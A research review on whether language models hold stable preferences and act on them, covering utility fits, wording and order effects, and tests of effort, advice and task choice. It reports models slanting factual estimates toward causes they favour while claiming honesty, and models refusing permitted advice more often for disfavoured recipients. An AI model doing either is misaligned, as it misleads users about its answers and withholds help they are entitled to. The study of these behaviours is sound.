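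*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides a cleaner demonstration, because its researchers chose the utility function themselves. They defined an investment's utility as its expected return minus β times its risk, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour one investment over another by the amount this formula implied. They then estimated β from the trained models' choices on new questions, getting 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. The formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in how strongly each trained model favoured one option over the other.

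In both experiments, training adjusted only the probabilities of letters, so the model never had to bring about an outcome to improve. Yet a utility function fits the second model's choices almost perfectly, which shows that such a fit is possible without any training in pursuing outcomes. The training may also have produced a goal, but the fit would look the same if it had not.

### Can an imitator have goals?

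Imitating someone who pursues goals may require pursuing goals. To predict a chess master's next move in an unfamiliar position, a program has to work out which moves are good, and a program that can do this reliably can also win games. A perfect imitation of the mouse that wants cheese would have to go left when the cheese moved left. An imitation that was good enough in every situation would meet the test for goal-directed optimization, and it would be odd to deny that it had a goal only because it learned by copying.

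The strength of this argument depends on what the model has to imitate. A model can reproduce people's answers about poverty and kayaks without being able to plan a campaign against poverty. The argument is more persuasive for models that learn from long records of people carrying out plans, changing them when something goes wrong, and completing them. Even then, a model might work out what a character would do without tending to do it outside that role.

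A related reply is that where a preference came from doesn't settle what role it plays now. Suppose someone first saved money because their parents did. To find out whether they now care about the savings, we would look at what they give up to protect them. Similarly, evidence that a model's ranking came from human text provides another explanation of why a utility function fits its choices. This makes the good fit weaker evidence of a goal, but it isn't evidence that the model has no goal.

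Some measured preferences also have no obvious source in human writing. Wang and colleagues, for example, report task preferences in language models that training doesn't readily explain. If such preferences are common, imitation of people can't fully explain what models prefer. But these preferences may have a human source that nobody has found yet, so the best evidence would come from changing what a model learns from and measuring what happens to its preferences.

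### Changing what a model learns from

The simplest comparison is between a base model, which has only been pretrained to predict text, and the same model after post-training, when developers train it further on example answers and ratings. If both had the same utilities, those utilities probably came from learning to predict text. If the utilities appeared only after post-training, they more likely came from the examples and ratings.

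Existing comparisons suggest that pretraining and post-training both matter. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models and found that post-training made the values in their answers more uniform and shifted them in a direction that varied by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) likewise found that post-training made Llama more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models less willing. These differences are hard to interpret because a base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) does not treat the differences it found between base and post-trained models as effects of post-training, because post-training teaches a model how to do the task as well as what to prefer.

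Training one base model on different data avoids much of this problem. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained the same models on two popular collections of example conversations. Training on WildChat, which contains real exchanges between people and a chatbot, raised a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral position on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The researchers think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, whose replies are in WildChat. The text a model imitates can therefore include other chatbots' writing, which might make chatbots resemble each other more than they resemble people.

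Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more tightly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then trained three base models on mixtures of examples from the two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The models' answers followed the mixture but exaggerated it. When one group supplied most of the examples, the models sided with that group at a rate even higher than its share of the data. On questions not covered in training, the answers shifted in the same direction but by less. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

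This helps explain how an imitator could be more decisive than the people it imitates. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people split about 71% to 29% on a typical pair of life stories, while GPT-5.4 nearly always repeats its choice. A model that exaggerates the majority in its training data would behave like this. But the experiment concerns post-training and survey opinions, so it doesn't show that pretraining has the same effect on rankings of kayaks and poverty. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on text that differs only in how writers rank certain outcomes, then fit utilities to both.

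Liu and colleagues also used their trained models as teachers for smaller models from several families. The smaller models picked up their teachers' political leanings even when the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. Failing to find a preference's source in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the preference came from somewhere else.

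## Experiments that change the wording, order or format of the question

If a single utility function guides a model's choices, wherever it came from, questions with the same meaning should yield the same utilities. A model that chooses a fall in poverty over a kayak should still do so when the options are labeled 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or when the kayak comes first. If the utilities change each time someone rephrases the question, the consistency of the model's answers depends on the format, which supports the worry that this consistency is shallow.

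Two wordings can yield utility functions that rank outcomes in the same order but put different distances between them. The agent would then make the same choices between guaranteed outcomes under both wordings, but could make different choices between lotteries.

Overall rankings can be very similar even when many individual choices change. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini by translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels to pairs such as Red and Blue, rewording the request, and placing the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, unlike randomly generated ones, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. However, if two sets of utilities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, they still disagree about which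 outcome is better in about 14% of random pairs, mostly pairs with similar utilities. A model that always ranks an asteroid strike far below a free horse can produce a high correlation even if its ranking of similar outcomes depends on the wording.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. These figures, which they call exchange rates, depend on comparisons between similar outcomes.

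To compute them, they estimated utilities for saving different numbers of people from each country from terminal illness. They then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people, b is the utility of saving one person, and a is how fast utility grows with the number. They left out groups whose curves fitted badly. The number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is the N that makes the two utilities equal:

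N = e^((b for Japan − b for the US)/(a for the US))

The exponential turns modest differences in utility into large exchange rates. If a is 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between the two values of b gives a rate of ten to one, half that gap gives about three to one, and no gap gives one to one. The exchange rate could therefore fall from ten to barely more than one without any change in the ranking of the countries.

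### What happens to the people who are not saved

A reader of the paper reran these experiments with the released code and suspected that the models understood the question differently from the researchers. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini had to choose between receiving $30 and a person being saved from a terminal illness that would otherwise kill them. It chose the money with a probability of 68%. It explained that the money would benefit it directly, and showed no sign of understanding that the person would die as a result. The reader thought the model was choosing between two pieces of news, and favored the unexpected $30 because people recover from illnesses every day.

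The paper's first author could not reproduce this answer and got a probability above 95% for saving the person. When the reader tried again, the same prompt sometimes gave about 60 to 40 for the money and sometimes about 90 to 10 for the person. The first author also pointed out that sums of money were near the bottom of the full ranking, and the reader accepted this.

The reader then changed the options so that each one stated what happened to everybody. A model that might originally have chosen between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims now chose between saving 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died and saving 500 Muslims while 600 Christians died. When the choice was between saving a life and receiving $30, GPT-4o-mini now preferred saving the life more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first. In the full experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences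 between nationalities and between religions, although the exchange rates did not reach one to one.

The first author replied that the original question was meant to be about news, and that the new wording describes different states of the world, so nobody should expect exactly the same utilities.

This reply protects the consistency of the utilities but weakens the claim about the value of lives. The reader showed why with an example about malaria, to which we add numbers. Suppose a model gives a utility of 1.0 to the news that a Nigerian with malaria was saved and −1.0 to the news that the patient died. Malaria is rare in the United States, so news of an American patient may point to an outbreak, and the model gives these two reports 0.2 and −1.8. Survival adds 2.0 in both countries, so the model values the two lives equally. But the original wording compares only the reports of survival,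 1.0 and 0.2, which makes the Nigerian life look more valuable. The new wording pairs each patient's survival with the other's death. If the utilities simply add up, it compares 1.0 − 1.8 with 0.2 − 1.0. Both are −0.8, so the model is indifferent, which matches the equal value it gives the two lives.

The first author objected that the experiment mentioned only "terminal illness", which occurs everywhere, so the news has no such extra implications. That should make the distortion smaller than in the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why the preferences became so much weaker when the reader changed the wording.

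The first author had a better reply about the ranking, which held up under several other rewordings. Adding "who would otherwise die" hardly changed even the sizes of the utilities. But the first author also agreed that models do not have a single utility function, and reported that exchange rates move much closer to one to one when a model reasons before it answers. On this view, a model really has both quick values, which produced the ten-to-one rate, and considered values, much as people have gut reactions and second thoughts. If so, the considered values are probably the better guide to what a model would do in a long task, since models now usually reason before they act.

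### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because it had to choose. For every pair of 11 countries, they had it rate its preference between saving a person from one and a person from the other. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it answered "No preference" every time. They conclude that such answers largely result from the question format.

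Pure indifference can't explain both results, because an indifferent agent's answers should also average out to a tie on the four-point scale. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that matters only when it has to pick. Or it may have a strong preference that it avoids stating when it can, perhaps because its training discouraged such statements. Mazeika and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

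The two explanations predict different choices when the numbers are unequal. A model with a slight leaning should save two people from a less favoured country over one from a favoured country, while a model that values one life from the favoured country as much as ten from the other should save the one. Preferences were weak when the options stated who would die, which suggests a slight leaning.

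### When position decides the answer

Swapping the two options can also change a model's choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They think this is how models express indifference when they have to pick a letter. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when it chose between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders.

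Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the two orders, so that answering A both times counts as a tie. They found that this markedly improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of models. We would expect this if models answer A both times mainly when the two outcomes have similar utilities.

Some readers objected that the order of the options can affect a model's choice more than their content does. When the reader who reran the experiments swapped the order of the $30 and the dying person, GPT-4o-mini's probability of saving the person went from 32% to 99.999%. Averaging the two figures gives about 66%, a mild preference for saving the person that the model didn't show in either order.

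A simple model covers both views. Suppose a language model picks the option in its favourite position unless the other option's utility is higher by more than c. When two utilities differ by less than c, it gives the same letter in both orders, and the average records a tie. If c is tiny, these ties are close to real indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues suppose. If c is large, averaging hides many real preferences, and the letter affects the choice more than much of the content does.

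Researchers could measure c by slowly improving one option. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it keeps answering "A" until the sum reaches $6,000, position can outweigh thousands of dollars. The three sums that Mazeika and colleagues report are too far apart to show which happens. A wide range of ties would also be a problem for the ranking, because $3,000 and $4,000 might both tie with the car even though the model would surely take $4,000 over $3,000.

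The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Researchers ask about each pair once in each order and record a tie if the model's choice changes. With so few answers, a tie could also come from chance, since an agent that tossed a coin would tie half the time. Each ranking also uses two to four questions that differ in meaning as well as wording. For example, one asks which person the model cares about more and another asks which it trusts more to do the right thing, so a model could answer them differently without being inconsistent.

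### Gains, losses and political terms

People are also sensitive to wording. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that threatened 600 people. When they said that one programme would save 200 of them, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

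In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment, and tested seven language models on them. They gave the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The models could recommend the action, recommend against it, or answer "uncertain". The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases overall, from 22% for a Qwen model to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. In a follow-up, three of the models changed their answers much less often when a question was repeated in the same words.

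But the answer reversed between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the odds described success to "no" when they described failure. A small shift along a scale from yes to no would produce this pattern by changing answers that were already near a boundary. The same shift could reverse some choices in an A-or-B question, which has no "uncertain" option. The answers were recommendations to a user, so they may reflect the models' judgments about good advice more than their own preferences.

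*Framing the Narrative* (2026) suggests that multiple-choice questions exaggerate the effect of wording. It compared ten models' answers to political questions that used either one side's preferred terms or the other's. The two sets of answers differed by 0.91 to 0.97 points in multiple choice, depending on the country, but by only 0.55 to 0.58 in open text.

Wording can also distort comparisons between languages. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's position on an economic left-right scale differed by 2.1 points between two languages when it was given the official version of a political questionnaire, but by almost zero when the questionnaire was paraphrased. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations across languages, but shifts like this could still be present, because a correlation doesn't change if every answer moves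 by the same amount.

### Do stated prices add up?

The distances between outcomes discussed so far came from fitting curves to choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) instead asked six models to state the distances directly, in dollars. They gave the models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, so the answers are the model's estimates of that person's utilities, not of its own.

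Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If an item has a value U(x) and a price p, and money counts dollar for dollar, then the answer to the second kind of question should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

where y is the second item and q its price. Suppose the model answers that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. The first flight is then a bargain by $100 and the second by $150, so the second could cost $50 more before the person became indifferent. If the model answers $20, no pair of dollar values can match all three answers.

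Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues then looked for the dollar values that best matched the average answers for each of nine combinations of a person's description and a set of items. For five of the models, even the best-fitting values missed the average answers by more than chance would explain in all nine combinations. For Qwen, this happened in four. In the table, "error" is the typical distance between the average answers and the best-fitting values, as a share of the prices. The last two columns cover 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question.

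| Model | Error for flights | Error for hotels | Answers clearly disagree | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

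Qwen has the largest error for hotels but the fewest clear disagreements, probably because its answers varied more between attempts. For flights, the errors are small enough that a single set of values would often be a useful approximation. Answers to the two kinds of question usually implied different amounts, but they rarely clearly favored opposite offers.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person regardless of what else they spend. Someone on a tight budget could violate this assumption without being confused. Ford and colleagues also did not ask people these questions. People's stated prices depend on wording too, so their results do not show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

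### Dividing money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a study from the US Federal Reserve system, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Most of the ten models in the study are small enough to run on a single machine. A player who cared only about money would keep everything, but most of the models chose a nearly even split.

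The researchers describe this with a utility function in which unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. For a player who ends up with x dollars while the other gets a smaller amount y,

U = x − β(x − y)

where β is how much the player dislikes being ahead. If the two divide $100, each extra dollar that the player keeps puts it $2 further ahead and so changes its utility by 1 − 2β. With β above 0.5, it does best to split the money evenly. With β below 0.5, it does best to keep it all. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than is typical for people.

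The even splits depended on how the question was presented, however. When Cook and colleagues hid the social setting, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange, the models moved towards keeping more. Switching from the first person to the third also changed their choices. Under the formula, a small change in preference could have a large effect, since moving β from 0.55 to 0.45 turns an even split into keeping everything.

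The currency exchange version is weak evidence of inconsistency because it removes the reason to share. Someone who divides a cake fairly with a friend doesn't try to be fair when trading currency. The change from first to third person is stronger evidence because the money and the players stay the same, although a model might interpret the third-person version as a request to predict what someone would do.

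Cook and colleagues also used control vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a network's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. These reliably moved the models towards keeping more money. This shows that changing a model's internal activity can alter its preference for equal splits, but it doesn't test whether the model's preferences are consistent. Similarly, if a drug made people greedier, that would not show that they had no stable preferences before they took it.

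In a second task, the models received a series of job offers and had to accept one or keep looking. Their choices were harder to fit with a single level of patience, and the preferences the researchers inferred were more fragile than in the dictator game. The dictator game may also be easier because the models were trained on text about it. Some of them referred to the economics literature in their written reasoning, so an even split may partly reproduce an answer from that text.

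### Which failures count against a stable ranking

A change of wording counts against any stable ranking only if it reverses a clear preference without changing what the options mean. Few of the results meet this condition. Yes-or-no answers rarely reversed when Zhang and colleagues switched between success and failure, and the two kinds of price question supported opposite offers in at most an eighth of cases. Strong position effects also count against the ranking, but mainly for outcomes close in utility. The claim that models stably rank outcomes is therefore safe for outcomes far apart in utility, such as a fall in poverty and a kayak, but doubtful for many that are close, such as saving people from two different countries.

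The exchange rates and the hotel prices fail in a different way, because the ranking of outcomes can stay the same while the distances between their utilities change. This is evidence against a single utility function that applies in every context. The maximizer reading depends on those distances, because an agent with several goals has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Its defenders can reply that a model has a different utility function in each context, but if every wording can have its own, utilities fitted to A-or-B answers no longer predict what the model will do when it faces the same outcomes during a task.

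None of these failures shows that a model has no goals. Tversky and Kahneman's participants reversed a clear preference when a few words changed, but that doesn't show that they didn't care whether 600 people lived. A doctor might make the same mistake on a questionnaire and still work through the night to save a patient.

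## Tests of whether fitted preferences carry over to other behaviour

We learn more about what a doctor wants from seeing her give up sleep for a patient than from her answers to a questionnaire. Researchers have looked for similar evidence in language models. They measure which outcomes a model prefers, then put it in a different situation and check whether it works harder, gives different advice or makes different decisions when a preferred outcome is at stake.

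When a utility function fitted to a model's choices also predicts its behaviour on a new task, the model may be trying to bring about the outcomes it prefers, or the task may just require the same evaluation in different words. For example, someone who ranks charities by how much good they do will recommend the best ones to a friend, even if they would never give up an evening to help any of them.

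### Better work for a preferred cause

Zhou and Ackerman ran the most direct test. They fitted utilities for seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

Each model then received a prompt describing an imaginary competition. If judges picked the model's work as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model had to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or an English translation of a Chinese passage, without mentioning the prize.

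Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the prize. Both prizes were the same kind of outcome, but one came from the top third of the tested model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two resulting pieces in both orders without seeing the prizes, and the majority verdict counted. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 in all.

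The researchers made three other comparisons. In one, the prize was always a healthcare project at a children's hospital, and only one prompt ended with a plea for maximum effort. In another, one prompt called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". In the last, a prompt with a harmful cause as the prize was compared with a prompt with no prize. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named prompt won, excluding ties.

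| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred prize | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

Preferred prizes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them. The plea lengthened essays by about 17 words and failure reports by about 66. A preferred prize added less than one word to the essays and less than two to the reports.

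The zero out of 28 is only limited evidence against a benefit from preferred prizes, because the threshold for success was high. More than half of the comparisons ended in ties, which left about 138 decided ones per combination, and the researchers corrected for making 28 tests at once. So a model would have had to win about 64% of the time for its preferred prizes to count as a success. The overall figure of 51.2% is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit from a preferred prize is probably small.

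A maximizer might still have an excuse. Most of the low-ranked prizes were good news too, such as saving one person instead of a thousand. Suppose an agent chooses its effort e to maximize

p(e) × v − c(e)

where p(e) is its chance of winning, v is the value of the prize and c(e) is the cost of effort. If effort costs nothing, the agent should do its best for any prize with a positive value, and the ranking of the prizes shouldn't matter.

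But such an agent would already be doing its best for the children's hospital, so a plea for effort wouldn't help. The plea helped a lot, so this explanation fails unless the models didn't care about the hospital or didn't realize they could do better. The researchers also compared preferred prizes directly with the hospital, and the prizes won only 48.6% of the time. If the models wanted those prizes and were indifferent to the hospital, the prizes should have won more often.

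Policies are a special case because a model may consider a low-ranked policy, such as a national ban on abortion, so bad that it would rather lose. In the 10% of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, and the excess over 50% came entirely from policies. This is the closest the results come to evidence of motivation, but larger utility gaps did not reliably produce more wins across all the comparisons.

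### Whether the prize is believable and effort is the right measure

The models could probably guess that no sponsor existed, so they might want the preferred outcomes and still have no reason to work for them. However, harmful prizes in the same competition lowered the quality of the work, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This is partial evidence against the objection, because it shows that the models didn't ignore the prizes altogether. When the models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion, and preferred prizes still didn't improve their essays.

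A prize can affect a model that doesn't believe the prize is real. Developers train models to hold back on harmful requests, and a model may refuse to give a bomb recipe even for a novel. The same training could make a model write a worse grant abstract whenever the prompt mentions a harmful cause. The researchers chose causes that models had probably learned to avoid, and this comparison did not use each model's own utilities. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the models held back because they wanted to prevent the outcome.

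Another objection is that effort is the wrong thing to measure. Developers train models to do good work for every user, so a model's preferences may have little effect on its effort. A lawyer who cares about poverty might work equally hard for every client and show that concern by donating to charity.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility to explain their own results in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They studied five unnamed frontier models and 72 possible donation recipients. One experiment used 9,427 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. A user asked the model for help with a question and said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a particular recipient.

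Two of the models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they ranked higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64, but the difference in accuracy was tiny. One of them went from 88.9% for its least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most-preferred. A third model tended to be less accurate for recipients it ranked higher (−0.24), and the last two showed no clear relationship. The researchers also gave the models harder tasks with tools such as web search, and compared each model's performance for its five favourite and five least favourite recipients. They found no reliable difference, but warn that their tests could have missed a small one.

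Extra effort may do little to raise scores on tests with right and wrong answers. Zhou and Ackerman turned to writing tasks after finding that urging models to try harder didn't raise their scores on standard maths, science and coding tests. The null results on such tests are therefore weaker evidence against the maximizer reading than the writing competition is.

A model's persistence could more easily differ from its preferences. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues told three models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up, in 50 runs per recipient, excluding runs in which the model refused. Separately, they asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would like a $10 donation to each recipient.

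The models tended to try more often for recipients they liked more. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 16 recipients, chance alone would produce a correlation as far from zero as Gemini's roughly one time in ten. But all three correlations were positive. The experiment is also closer to the doctor's night at the hospital than an A-or-B question is, because the main reason to retry a failed payment is to get the money to the recipient.

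However, a model could also give up early because it is wary of a recipient. In one run, Claude tried three times to pay an animal charity, then reported the problem and asked the user what to do next. A cautious model might ask sooner when a payment looked controversial, even if it didn't care where the money went.

Claude and Gemini also tried hardest when they could choose the recipient, and made fewer attempts when the user told them to pay the same recipients. The value of the donation can't explain this, because the money would go to the same place. Perhaps an instruction that leaves the choice to the model also makes it more likely to continue without checking with the user.

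### Advice and refusals

Preferences predict advice much better than they predict effort. Slama and colleagues asked each model about all 2,556 pairs of recipients and used the answers to rank them. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The ranking from this advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original ranking, depending on the model. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation between rank and suggested amount was 0.80 to 0.91.

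These correlations are not very impressive because the questions are so similar. The original question asked which recipient had the most positive impact on the world. A model with a stable opinion about that will naturally recommend the same recipient to a user who wants to donate, so the advice mostly repeats the evaluation. The researchers think their results probably reflect associations the model learned in training, not the pursuit of a goal.

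The same point applies to one of their control experiments, in which the models put recipients in alphabetical order, once through pairwise questions and once as a complete list. The two orders matched almost perfectly (0.999 or higher). This order would also predict a model's advice to someone arranging an index, but that would not show that the model wants recipients with names early in the alphabet to succeed.

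Refusing is less similar to answering the original question, because nobody asked the models when to refuse. The researchers removed a phrase that had encouraged the models to comply and repeated each question until they got a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the recipients ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing to give advice, saying that the decision was a personal one in 96–99% of refusals about their most-preferred recipients and 51–61% of refusals about their least-preferred.

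A user could therefore get less help with some causes without knowing why. But a model that wanted the better recipient to get the money would gain little by refusing to compare two bad ones. A simpler explanation is that developers train models to avoid controversy, so models both rate controversial recipients lower and refuse more often when asked about them. On the yes-or-no questions, one model refused more often when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low (0.69), while another refused more often when the recipient was one it ranked high (−0.54). This difference makes it harder to explain all the refusals as attempts to direct money to preferred recipients.

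Preferences can also affect a model's answer when the user asks it to set them aside. Betley and colleagues asked models to pick one of two leisure activities completely at random for a group of friends. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick activities that they had rated more highly in other conversations. The preference therefore affects more than the ratings, but it could bias the pick unintentionally, as a favourite number can bias someone trying to choose numbers at random.

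### Changing an answer to change what happens

A different experiment by Betley and colleagues gives stronger evidence that models select actions for their results. The researchers asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of unusual quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers swapped the two causes in half of the conversations.

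The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should land on the side that gave the good cause the money half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one conversation, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 insisted that its estimate was honest as it went from 54 million spots to 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million.

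A general preference for high or low numbers can't explain this, because the estimates changed direction when the researchers swapped the causes. The models behaved like the mouse that turns left after the cheese has moved, even though the user had asked for accuracy. This meets the main requirement for goal-directed optimization within a single conversation.

The result doesn't show that the models maximize their fitted utilities, because the researchers called the causes "good" and "bad" without using a utility fit. The models may also have been trying to please the user, which would be a goal too, but a different one from reducing global poverty. The bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. In another version, the estimate decided whether the user or the friend got to choose the charity, and the Claude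 models leaned towards letting the user choose.

The bet may have affected behaviour more than the writing competition did because the bet made clear exactly which answers would lead to the good cause. In the competition, the model had to improve a piece of writing enough to impress unknown judges. A model could be inclined to give a different number to help a good cause but not to work harder for one.

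### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most of these tests start from stated preferences. Wang and colleagues instead collected revealed preferences by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. Economists similarly give people the option they choose, such as a mug or $5, so that they have a reason to choose the one they want.

In one experiment, models chose between completing a set number of items and completing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. If the models had only a preference for writing less, they should have chosen the short version equally often for both kinds. They generally chose it more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that required a similar amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models,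 with a correlation of 0.83 among those that always reasoned before answering.

In another experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. The researchers took most of the questions from Quora. They also let models write about whatever they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine kinds of real ones. The gap between the most and least popular kinds typically implied that a model would choose the more popular one 97% of the time. The models also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

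The leisure result may partly reflect the models' response to the style of the questions. Language models wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions.

In the last experiment, the models chose between pairs of professional tasks from different industries and tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, but the models had no information about this cutoff and began the work as if they had to finish it.

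These choices avoid the objection that a model's answers to questions about global poverty have no consequences, because its reply decides which task it does next. They also show that preferences remain orderly when a choice has consequences. For the Quora questions, circular preferences were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). The evidence was weaker for professional tasks, where the correlation was only −0.25 when the researchers left out models with a strong bias towards the first or second option. This could easily be due to chance.

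However, the heuristic reading can explain the choices as well as the maximizer reading. A rule such as "avoid long lists of dull items" would lead a model to pick the short version and then do it, as the instructions require. Researchers could distinguish the two readings by telling the model that it will have to do whichever task it doesn't name. A model that wanted to avoid sorting 160 words would then name that task, while a model that followed the rule would still name the shorter task.

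### Stated costs and costs inferred from decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated priorities with the priorities their decisions imply. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision.

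If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs of the three options are

Ill: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Healthy: p × cost of a missed illness

Defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, the best decision is "healthy" when p is below 12.5%, "ill" when p is above 50%, and "defer" in between. A researcher who sees only the decisions and the probabilities can work out the relative penalties from these two switching points. At 50%, "ill" and "defer" have the same expected penalty, so the penalty for deferring must be half that for a false alarm. At 12.5%, "healthy" and "defer" have the same expected penalty, so the penalty for deferring must be one-eighth that for a missed illness. The penalty for a missed illness is therefore four times that for a false alarm. Real decisions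 don't switch at such exact points, so the researchers looked for the penalties that made the observed decisions most probable.

These inferred costs matched between 61% and 82% of the models' decisions. The researchers also asked the models which costs they would use, both in general and for particular patients, and these stated costs matched only 24% to 60%. The gap was largest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, where the inferred costs matched 82% of decisions and the stated general costs matched 24%. For Llama, the costs it stated for particular patients matched almost as many decisions as the inferred ones (60.4% against 61.3%).

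This comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers tested them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and a formula can match that behaviour while revealing little about what the model cares about. The comparison is better evidence against trusting a model's account of its priorities than for the accuracy of the inferred ones.

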